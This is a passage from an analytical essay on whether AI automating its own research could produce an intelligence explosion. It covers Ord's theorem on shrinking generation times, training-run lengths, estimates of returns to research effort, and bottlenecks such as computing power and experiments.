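Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, narrowed the gap between the two cases. In his equations, the growing quantity, x, starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to x raised to some power. Every power above 1 leads to a mathematical singularity, but the singularity comes later when the power is closer to 1, at time 10 for a power of 1.1 and time 100 for a power of 1.01. Moravec then tried a rate of x × (1 + log x), which rises only slightly faster than x. This gives a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially, and x stays finite at all times. When he squared the bracketed term, the mathematical singularity returned.

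Ord translates the threshold into generation times. If the machines of generation n are n times as fast as the first ones, the intervals between generations shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite, but the sum is finite if they are n² times as fast. The exact boundary lies just above n, at n × log n × log(log n) × ..., where each new factor is the logarithm of the one before. The table applies four patterns of speedup to a first generation of two years.

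| How generation times shrink | First intervals (years) | Time for 20 generations | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each half the last | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4.0 years | 4 years |
| Two years divided by n² | 2, 0.5, 0.22, 0.13 | 3.2 years | 3.3 years |
| Each 10% shorter than the last | 2, 1.8, 1.62, 1.46 | 17.6 years | 20 years |
| Two years divided by n | 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5 | 7.2 years | never |

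Of these two runs, only the one in which generation times fall by 10 per cent ends in a mathematical singularity. Yet the run in which generation n takes two years divided by n completes 20 generations ten years earlier, and after 29 years it has completed about a million. Knowing whether the mathematics contains an infinity is therefore little help in predicting how much will happen in the next decade.

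### What continuous equations leave out

Solomonoff and Moravec used differential equations, in which every small gain feeds back into growth at once. But a better AI system has to exist before it can work on its successor. Ord compares this with the howl of a microphone placed near a loudspeaker. The sound has to cross the room before the microphone can pick it up again, so the volume rises in steps. If they are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, short enough for a smooth curve to describe the howl well. The steps in AI development can last months or years.

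A delay of that size keeps capability finite and postpones the take-off by several years. The hyperbolic curve in the first section grew at a rate of A²/10 and reached infinity at year 10. Suppose the same gains arrive only once a year, so that each year's capability is last year's A plus A²/10. Capability is then about 6 at year 10, 58 at year 13, 16,000 at year 15 and 26 million at year 16. Growth still becomes extremely fast, but capability is finite in every later year too.

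For exponential growth, the frequency of compounding matters little. A savings account that pays 10 per cent once a year grows by 10 per cent a year, while one that compounds the same rate continuously grows by about 10.5 per cent. A mathematical singularity, however, requires gains to compound infinitely often before a fixed date. Differential equations allow this because they have no shortest step. A fixed generation time rules it out, as does any minimum generation time.

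This overturns an assumption in recent economic models of AI research. Those models make growth depend on capability raised to a power, and in that family every case of super-exponential growth is also hyperbolic. Super-exponential growth that never becomes infinite looks like a freak case, confined to formulas such as Moravec's x × (1 + log x). Once each generation takes a definite time, Ord argues, it becomes the normal case. (Kurzweil had already preferred a formula of this kind in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.)

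### Ord's theorem

In Ord's model, each generation has its own gain and its own length. He proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold. The first, the Zeno condition, is that the lengths of the generations have a finite sum. It is named after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many ever-shorter stages. The second, the boundlessness condition, is that capability eventually passes every finite level if the generations continue for ever.

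If the generation times have no finite sum, as when every generation takes the same time, only finitely many generations fit before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date. If capability has an upper bound, no number of generations will take it past that bound. But if the generation times have a finite sum and capability has no upper bound, infinitely many generations finish by some date, and capability passes every finite level by then.

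A mathematical singularity requires both conditions, however strongly one of them holds. In the first section's run of quicker but smaller generations, the intervals of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on sum to two years, so the Zeno condition holds. But the gains shrink so quickly that capability only approaches four times its starting level, so boundlessness fails. Ord also gives two extreme cases. In one, generation times shrink as 1/n and each generation multiplies A by 2 to the power A, but there is no mathematical singularity. In the other, generation times shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n<sup>1.01</sup>, and capability reaches infinity even though generation n adds only 1/n to it.

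But the numbers in this pair are counterintuitive. If A starts at 1 and the first generation takes a year, the case without a singularity produces a 620-digit figure in just over two years, while the other case takes about a century to reach infinity. The theorem shows that an infinity requires the generations to shorten but does not require the gains to grow. It does not establish which processes would be faster or more dangerous.

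No finite record of generation times can establish or rule out either of the theorem's conditions, because both concern an infinite series. Times of 12, 6 and 3 months could keep falling towards zero or level off at 3. Ord therefore treats measured acceleration as limited evidence, and adds that it matters how quickly and how far generation times can fall.

Only shrinking generation times can produce an infinity, and doubling times can shrink while generation times stay the same. In the first section's run with rising gains, doubling times shrank in the same proportions as the intervals in Solomonoff's series. But the fourth generation of that run contains eight doublings of ⅛ of a year each, so it still lasts a full year, as does every later generation.

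Generation time is also a more practical measure than doubling time, which depends on the scale used to measure capability. The time from one system to the successor it helps to build can be calculated from their dates.

### A shortest possible generation

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose capability doubles in each generation, so that a millionfold gain takes about 20 generations. Suppose also that the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, until generation time reaches a minimum. With no minimum, the 20 generations take 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... months, or about 24 months in total. With a minimum of one month, the first four generations take 22.5 months and the remaining 16 take a month each, for a total of 38.5 months.

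| Shortest possible generation | Thousandfold gain (10 doublings) | Millionfold gain (20 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 24 months |
| 1 week | 25 months | 27 months |
| 1 month | 28.5 months | 38.5 months |
| 3 months | 42 months | 72 months |
| 6 months | 66 months | 126 months |
| 12 months (no speed-up) | 120 months | 240 months |

A one-month minimum prevents infinitely many generations from fitting into a finite time, but it keeps most of the speedup, since 38.5 months is less than a sixth of the 20 years needed if generations stayed the same length. A six-month minimum limits the speedup much more, cutting the 20 years only by about half.

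The assumption that each generation takes half as long as the last matters at least as much. If each generation is only 10 per cent shorter than the last, the millionfold gain takes nearly nine years. A one-month minimum then makes no difference, because the twentieth generation still takes more than a month and a half. Critics are right that generation times cannot reach zero, but for the coming decades it is more useful to ask how fast they fall.

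Ord expects an intelligence explosion to pass through several phases if there is a minimum generation time. At first, human researchers set the pace and growth is exponential. As AI systems take over more of the work, generation times fall towards machine speed and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate than at first. Eventually growth slows as capability approaches some limit. This sequence assumes that each generation multiplies capability by a constant factor, which Ord finds quite plausible. If each generation added a constant amount instead, growth after the acceleration would be linear.

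In the example with a one-month minimum, the accelerating phase lasts 22.5 months and raises capability only 16-fold. Acceleration then stops, but capability keeps doubling every month for 16 months, growing by a further factor of about 65,000. An observer who expected an explosion to show up as ever-shorter doubling times would see them level off just before most of the growth. Ord points out that even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

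### What a generation takes today

Ord's range of generation times, from seconds to decades, covers several improvement loops that run at the same time in AI development. The quickest changes only the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. Improving pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, is at the slow end.

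The fast loops change very little of the system. An AI agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold may find some improvements, but the model inside stays the same, and Ord expects the gains to run out quickly. Under his theorem, this loop comes closest to meeting the condition on time but probably fails the condition on capability. New chips allow much further gains, but each generation takes years.

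Chan, Winter and colleagues note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually has to wait for manufacturing and construction. This difference is one reason for the current interest in software. The wait for hardware may be getting longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year to the build time. On current trends, a company would have a trillion-dollar computing cluster in about 2030, but the added lead times would delay it to about 2035.

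Chan and colleagues also calculate what a software loop might do after AI takes over all of the research. They start from recent estimates that software improvements double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. On their central estimates, each doubling then takes about 76 per cent as long as the last, so nine doublings take about 17 months, and the ninth takes roughly two weeks.

This calculation includes no minimum generation time, and two weeks is much shorter than a frontier training run, which can take three months or more. During a three-month run, the software would go through about six doublings that the model in training could not fully use. Chan and colleagues say that long training runs might slow progress, but that direct evidence on how much is lacking. There are ways around this delay, such as repeatedly training a finished model further, but nobody knows how much they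 would help.

### Release dates and generations

The intervals between major model releases are the easiest to observe. Epoch AI found that GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, led its index of language model capabilities for about a year, and that the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a news report on the same index, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

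The drop from a year to seven weeks is in the time between new leaders, not in generation time. Five companies that each set a new record every 35 weeks, evenly staggered, would produce a new leader every seven weeks even if none of them had become faster. The intervals within one company are longer. Of the record-setting models that Epoch AI lists, OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, o1 in December and o3 the following April, at intervals of 96 and 120 days. These intervals don't show generations getting shorter, though two are too few to establish a trend.

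Broader counts give mixed evidence on whether releases are speeding up. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology, found a median gap of about three and a half months between large steps at the frontier, and no change in the rate of releases by the major companies from November 2025. *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested a claim by Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, that releases were speeding up only at Anthropic and OpenAI. It counted 13 major releases since early 2023 for Anthropic, 11 for OpenAI, 8 for Google, 7 for Meta and 5 for DeepSeek, and found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had sped up. Both findings could be correct, because Tunguz pooled the companies and looked at a much shorter period.

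Even a clear rise in how often one company releases models would not show whether its generation time had shortened. A couple who have a child every two years have not shortened the human generation. A company can develop several models at once and release one every three months, although each took a year to build and was developed without help from the model released just before it. It can also use a model internally for months before releasing it to the public. Generation time runs from when a system begins to do useful work on a successor to when that successor can begin to do the same. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

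### The length of training runs

Training takes up a large part of the time needed to produce a new model, and training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI found that training time across 38 leading language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Developers have used the extra time to train larger and more capable models.

There is an economic limit to the length of training runs. If a company wants to finish a model by a certain date, starting earlier gives it more training time but commits it to older algorithms and chips. Epoch AI estimated that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile at recent rates of progress, and it expected the trend toward longer runs to reach that limit around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029.

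A simple version of the trade-off reproduces this figure. If efficiency grows at a continuous rate g, the best length for a run is 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year. Together these give a g of about 1.4 per year and a best length of 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length by the same formula would be about one month, because a company that spent longer would be training with badly outdated methods. Faster software progress would therefore give companies a strong reason to shorten their runs, even though runs have been getting longer so far.

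The obvious way to shorten training runs without giving up capability is to use more chips. The original Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, took 12 hours to train on 8 chips, and Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model from Meta, took about two months on around 16,000. But according to an Epoch AI text copied on Longterm Wiki, using more chips in a single run also means moving more data each second, both within and between chips. That limits how many chips can usefully share a run of a given length.

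### Would retraining block an explosion?

*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, gives two estimates that differ a good deal. Both concern a period when AI does all the research and the stock of computers stays fixed.

Davidson estimates that, without retraining, software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubled, though the number might be as low as two or higher than ten. Retraining adds a step to each generation, and that step must also take half as long for the whole process to run twice as fast. A company can achieve this by using one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally good model with half the computing, in half the time, instead of training a more capable one. The pace then doubles after six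 doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. Retraining weakens the most explosive scenarios most, because a pace that would otherwise have doubled with every doubling of efficiency now needs two.

This is a good answer to the claim that retraining must stop acceleration altogether. But it depends on companies being able to spread a training run over more chips as they shorten it, and Davidson acknowledges that retraining could slow an explosion much more if they can't. It also assumes that training runs have been getting steadily shorter while AI took over the research.

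The second estimate does not assume that training runs get steadily shorter. It uses two spreadsheet models in which, when full automation arrives, a training run still takes 100 days and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. One model applies each improvement immediately. In the other, half of the computing power goes to continual retraining, so better algorithms raise the AI's ability only as new training accumulates. The table gives the number of months until software efficiency becomes infinite in the equations. Davidson interprets this as the time until some real limit stops the improvement.

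| Software doublings before the pace doubles | Without retraining | With retraining, first run of 100 days | With retraining, first run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

In these runs, retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months if training runs still take three months when it begins, but much more likely to do so if they already take a month or less. The difference between 20 per cent and a factor of three therefore comes mostly from how suddenly automation arrives. Companies have time to shorten their training runs if it arrives gradually, but if it comes as a surprise, the first fully automated generation takes as long to train as the last one developed by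 humans.

The slower estimate looks like the safer starting point, because training runs had been growing longer. Even that estimate may be too fast, because the spreadsheet adds new training to old in a continuous stream, whereas a company that starts from scratch gets no benefit until the new run has caught up with the old model. But both estimates leave out improvements that need no new pretraining run, such as better tools, further training of a finished model and cheaper ways of running it. According to Forethought's note, these could make a very fast explosion possible without retraining from scratch.

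## Diminishing returns: whether improvements get harder faster than researchers multiply

Faster training only helps if researchers keep finding improvements to put into the next system, and in most fields improvements get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues found falling returns to research in every area they studied. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chipmakers kept up that pace for decades, but by 2014 doing so took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

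The study measures research productivity as percentage growth per researcher. By that measure, a fixed number of researchers who kept chip density growing at 35 per cent a year would have constant productivity. In an earlier version of the study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated that productivity in chip research fell by 6.8 per cent a year, halving every decade. Productivity in research on seed yields fell by about 5 per cent a year, and productivity in research on cancer and heart disease fell at a similar rate. Research productivity also fell at more than 85 per cent of the companies in their sample.

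American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has drifted down, so research productivity across the whole economy has fallen by a factor of 41. New fields, such as semiconductors after the combustion engine, have therefore not made up for the exhaustion of old ones. If they had, research productivity could have fallen in every industry and still held steady for the economy as a whole.

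Thorstad argues that self-improving AI would also face diminishing returns. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs, and by the 2000s the same amount produced less than one. Thorstad grants that AI systems would have one advantage, since they learn quickly and remember a great deal, while people must learn more and more before they reach the frontier of a field. Otherwise, he argues, AI systems would face the same difficulty, because the easier ideas run out regardless of who does the research.

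He is right about that, but as he says himself, his claim concerns what a fixed amount of research achieves. In an automated loop the amount grows, because every gain in efficiency lets the same computers run more automated researchers. Chan and colleagues calculate that even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand a fully automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. So the objection holds only if improvements get harder faster than the researchers multiply.

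### Counting papers

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a toy model to compare how fast AI researchers multiply with how fast improvements get harder. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same computers can therefore run two researchers.

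Suppose each researcher writes one paper a month, and each doubling of the workforce takes three times as many papers as the one before. If the first doubling takes two papers, the second takes six, which two researchers write in three months. The third takes 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

Now suppose each doubling takes only 50 per cent more papers than the last. Two researchers write the three papers for the second doubling in a month and a half, and the third doubling takes just over a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so in the model infinitely many fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is exactly twice as many papers for each doubling, because the workforce also doubles each time.

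### The research equation

Economists usually describe research with an equation of this form:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology. For AI software, it can stand for the number of researchers of a given ability that a fixed stock of computers could run. The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises, and δ is a constant that sets the units (unrelated to Chalmers's δ).

L is the amount of research labour, and λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists normally expect λ to be below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. If λ is 0.75, doubling the workforce raises the pace by 68 per cent.

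β describes how much harder improvements get as the technology advances. If β is 0, they don't get harder at all, and a constant workforce produces exponential growth. With a β of 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth that a constant workforce can achieve by 29 per cent. For any β above 0, growth with a fixed number of researchers slows down, as Thorstad expects.

Full automation ties L to A. If better software lets the same computers run proportionally more researchers, then L = kA, where k is a constant, and the equation becomes:

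dA/dt = δk^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives a percentage growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), and the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Doublings get shorter when λ is larger than β, or in other words when the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the returns to research effort, the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. (Ord defines r differently, so values from that paper are not comparable with the ones here.)

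The table starts each run with a doubling that takes six months.

| | λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 (r = 1.5) | λ = 0.5, β = 0.5 (r = 1) | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.84 | 1 | 1.07 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.3 months | 6 months | 11 months |
| Time for 10 doublings | 31 months | 60 months | 84 months |
| Time for 20 doublings | 37 months | 120 months | 251 months |
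| Time for infinitely many | 38 months | never | never |

β is the same in all three columns, so ideas get harder to find at the same rate in the run that explodes and the run that fizzles. Evidence that research is getting harder cannot tell the two apart unless it comes with evidence about λ.

Software can improve quickly even in a fizzle. In the run with an r of 0.8, software still improves a thousandfold in seven years. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in the first year. They think this is roughly as fast as AI improves today with the help of growing hardware and budgets, but the AI would already be good enough to do all the research.

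How quickly progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, not on their ratio, r. A λ of 0.3 and a β of 0.2 also give an r of 1.5, but each doubling takes 93 per cent as long as the last instead of 84 per cent, and the first ten doublings take 45 months instead of 31.

### What Moore's law implies about r

When research labour (L) grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of technology (A) settles at r times that of L. Dividing a technology's historical growth rate by that of the research effort behind it therefore gives a simple estimate of r.

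Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year, and research effort must have grown by about 6.8 per cent a year to offset the fall in productivity, which makes r about 5. Chips are the standard example of diminishing returns, yet their r was far above the threshold for an explosion. Eth and Davidson cite similar figures from Davidson's earlier work, about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022, though they suspect both are somewhat too high.

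Chip progress did not become explosive, because people did the research, and their number grew by about 7 per cent a year however good the chips became. An r above 1 leads to explosive progress only once the technology does the research itself.

However, the estimate does not carry over directly to AI software. As Chan and colleagues point out, Bloom measures research effort by spending, which includes laboratories and equipment as well as salaries. In a software intelligence explosion only the labour grows, so the relevant r is lower. The value of r also varies greatly between fields, and Bloom's figures imply only about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole.

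### Estimates for AI software

The closest evidence comes from the history of algorithms. Of the five fields for which Epoch AI had estimated r, Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant to today's most advanced AI. Between 2012 and 2022, the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about every nine months. Epoch AI compared this with growth in the number of researchers, and its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90 per cent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for the other four fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

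Eth and Davidson also give a rough estimate of r for algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm improved by 28 per cent a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year. The ratio of these rates gives an r of 4, though they advise treating this estimate with a lot of scepticism.

All these estimates leave out two sources of progress. Better tools and further training of a finished model multiply the gains from better training algorithms, and some software improvements make AI more capable instead of reducing the computing power it needs. Eth and Davidson think each of these could as much as double r, and their best guess before considering hardware is between 1 and 4. But researchers made the historical gains while their computing power was growing every year. For a fixed stock of computers, Eth and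 Davidson lower the range to between 0.5 and 2. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion has at least a decent chance of happening after full automation, but that nobody can be confident either way.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's newer estimates have central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Chan and colleagues report 90 per cent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, so only the language-model interval excludes a fizzle.

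Ho and Whitfill have serious doubts about their own data. They used publication records in each field to measure research effort, but ideas move between fields. Language models rely on residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision, so a count of language researchers misses the people who developed it. Counting everyone in AI would be no better, because most of their work has nothing to do with language models. For output, they had only an average rate of software progress and had to assume it was constant.

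Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the equation holds so far outside its usual range. Economists developed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, but they apply it to a workforce that might grow by several orders of magnitude within a few years. And if research needs computing power as well as thought, one standard correction for a fixed stock of computers divides their estimates by three, leaving them all below 1. They recommend experiments, such as randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and comparing how much they discover.

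Chan and colleagues also point out that the estimates of r measure how cheaply developers can train a model, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends most directly on how cheaply a trained model runs. Cheaper training can produce a more capable model, but the calculation then has to assume that each gain in capability is worth a proportionate number of extra researchers. This assumption is a version of the proportionality thesis that someone could at least try to measure. It could also be wrong in a way that makes an explosion more likely, since no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace one genius.

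### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to work out how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The difference of 0.39 means that each doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the last. After about eight and a half doublings, or roughly a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as it is now.

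The λ of 1.40 in this calculation is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers overnight would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas the usual assumption is that extra researchers get in each other's way. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, reaching the tenfold pace takes about three years. Progress would still accelerate, but the date depends heavily on λ, which the historical data barely constrain.

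With these values, the equation also reaches infinity at about 19 months, only two months after the calculation ends at the tenfold pace. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the model breaks down as it approaches that point, since researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. A minimum generation time would also limit the pace. They describe their result as what would happen if r stayed at these levels and no other bottleneck emerged. On the other hand, they assume that progress starts at today's pace on the day AI takes over, although the new workforce might be equivalent to millions of top researchers. If the pace jumped immediately, the whole timeline would be shorter.

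### How many years fit into one

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, includes that jump. Its simulations begin when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company then has 900 times as much research labour but the same stock of computers, and software progress becomes only 2 to 32 times as fast (median 8). After that, r determines whether the pace rises or falls. Davidson and Houlden let r range from 0.4 to 3.6 (median 1.2) and make it decline towards zero as software approaches its limits.

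Compression can be measured as the number of years of AI progress, at the 2020–2024 pace, that fit into one calendar year. If software accounts for only half of recent progress and growing computing power for the rest, achieving three years of AI progress through software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements.

The table compares their results with a simple alternative in which the pace of software progress jumps by the same range of factors and then stays constant.

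| Amount of progress | Their simulations | Same initial jump, constant pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more within a year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years or more within a year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years or more within four months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years or more within four months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the feedback loop hardly changes the odds, because the runs that accelerate roughly balance those that slow down. The headline figures of about 60 and 20 per cent therefore mostly reflect the assumption about the initial jump. Feedback matters much more for the chance of a short burst, because several years of progress can fit into four months only if the pace keeps rising for a while.

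Progress in Davidson and Houlden's typical run also accelerates much less than in the calculation by Chan and colleagues. With the median values, each doubling at first takes 97 per cent as long as the one before, compared with 76 per cent in the Chan calculation, although r is above 1 in both. Davidson and Houlden assume that researchers get in each other's way and that thinking accounts for only half of software progress.

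Critics objected that the evidence for the model's inputs is too thin to justify its complexity. For example, to reach their median for r, Davidson and Houlden start from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and double it to 2.8, because better training makes AI systems more capable as well as cheaper. They raise it to 4 for improvements made after training. Then they lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments has stopped growing, to 1.7 because researchers no longer get easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen before full automation arrives. The result is close to the starting figure only because large upward and downward corrections happen to cancel.

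The estimate of the initial jump relies partly on a survey of five researchers, whose estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20. The distance to the limits of software is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden put it at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude by combining guesses about separate sources of improvement. They allow a factor of 3 to 30 for learning algorithms better than the brain's, for instance, but do not explain why it could not be 300.

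They admit most of this. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, put little faith in the specific numbers, and provide an online version where other people can enter their own. That is a reasonable case for writing the assumptions down, but it does not make the percentages better evidence. A wider range for the limits would make extreme outcomes more likely, so the uncertainty is no reason to expect a mild explosion. In a variant where AI takes over research gradually, with higher values for r and more room for improvement, the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rises from 18 to 32 per cent.

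### When r is below 1

Even an r well below 1 would not rule out explosive growth if the loop included more than software. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) models a whole economy in which AI can replace human labour. It defines explosive growth as a rise in world output of more than 30 per cent in a year, about ten times the usual rate. In the model, the economy can reinvest its output in research, more machines and more computers to run AI workers.

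Output in this model equals A, the level of technology, multiplied by the stock of capital raised to some power. (Erdil and Besiroglu call this power β, but it is unrelated to the β in the research equation.) If the power is 1, doubling all the machines and AI workers doubles output. Growth is hyperbolic whenever r plus this power is greater than 1.

With Bloom's economy-wide r of 0.32, the power on capital only has to exceed 0.68. If it is 1, doubling both the research effort and the capital stock eventually raises output by 1.32 doublings, or about two and a half times. That output can pay for more than another doubling of both inputs, so growth accelerates despite diminishing returns to research. This result doesn't support a software intelligence explosion, because it also requires more computers, and building those takes longer than copying a program.

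A second argument in the paper does not depend on new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that matching a human brain's computing power with 2023 hardware cost about 15,000 dollars for each AI worker. If software could use that computing power as well as a brain does, and each AI worker were only as productive as the average American worker, an economy that saved a fifth of its output could add AI workers fast enough to grow by 30 per cent a year. If the hardware wore out at about 30 per cent a year, the economy would have to save two-fifths, as some East Asian economies have done. Growth would be exponential, at a constant rate about ten times today's.

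Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warn that the prediction relies on using growth models well outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a reply on the blog of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, objects that small changes in an exponent can completely change what such models predict. When growth depends on capital alone, an exponent slightly below 1 makes growth fade, while one slightly above 1 sends output to infinity. The objection is weaker when research is part of the loop, because an r of 0.32 leaves a wide margin. But the reply also denies that r would stay at 0.32, arguing that without a major breakthrough, the returns to adding more AI researchers would shrink towards zero, much as an extra worker is worth little to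 a country with an almost unlimited supply of migrant labour. If so, the margin disappears and the original objection applies again.

The comparison with migrant labour is only an analogy, and neither side has data on a research workforce that grows a thousandfold. In Bloom's data, American research effort grew 23-fold over eight decades and returns fell as the work went on, which β already accounts for. For r to fall, λ would have to shrink or β would have to rise as the workforce grew. Both are plausible, but the historical record alone cannot establish either.

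The reply's other objections, about whether gains in one industry add up across an economy and who would buy all the output, concern economic growth rather than the improvement of AI. There is much less disagreement about research itself. The reply accepts that adding AI researchers might work for scientific output, because knowledge is in some sense an endless frontier. It even predicts an intelligence explosion, followed by a dramatic but temporary rise in economic growth that would stay well short of a sustained 30 per cent a year.

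## Inputs that do not speed up: computing power, experiments and tasks left to people

AI research requires computers for experiments, data for training models and, for now, people to do whatever AI cannot. Copying an automated researcher ten thousand times does not add to any of these, but the calculations so far mostly treat research as one activity that speeds up as researchers are added.

How much a slow part holds back a project depends on its share of the work. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is:

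1/((1−p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI can speed up 90 of them, so that p is 0.9. If AI does that part ten times faster, it takes 9 days and the whole project takes 19, a speed-up of 5.3. If AI does it a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 days, a speed-up of 9.2. Even if AI finished its part instantly, the other 10 days would remain, so the project can go at most ten times faster. A thousandfold speed-up would require AI to take over at least 99.9 per cent of the work.

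The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this kind of reasoning to whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). When machines get rapidly better at some tasks, the tasks that only people can do make up a growing share of production costs and end up limiting how fast the economy grows. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Tadepalli (2026) says in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this effect is why Aghion, Jones and Jones stress full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

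Thorstad applies their argument to algorithms, which consist of many smaller processes such as searching, storing and calculating. If programmers can speed up only the processes that take nine-tenths of the running time, the algorithm gets at most ten times faster. Some processes may already be close to their best achievable performance, and better hardware requires mines, factories and power supplies that nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight. Thorstad concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion.

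The formula implies a fixed limit on the speedup only if AI's share of the work stays fixed. The limit is tenfold while AI does nine-tenths of the work. If AI takes over half of the remaining tenth, the limit rises to twentyfold, and if it takes over half of what is then left, to fortyfold.

Some bottlenecks will probably remain for a while. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of model training than others, which would produce "growth spurts". If two necessary processes each use half of the computing power and AI improves only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. Individual processes also have physical limits, so code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can only become twice as efficient.

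### How far thinking can replace experiments

The formula also assumes that the slow part cannot shrink, but researchers with more time to think might design better experiments and need fewer of them. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs (p in the formula), its productivity at those tasks (s) and the strength of the bottlenecks, which economists usually measure by the elasticity of substitution.

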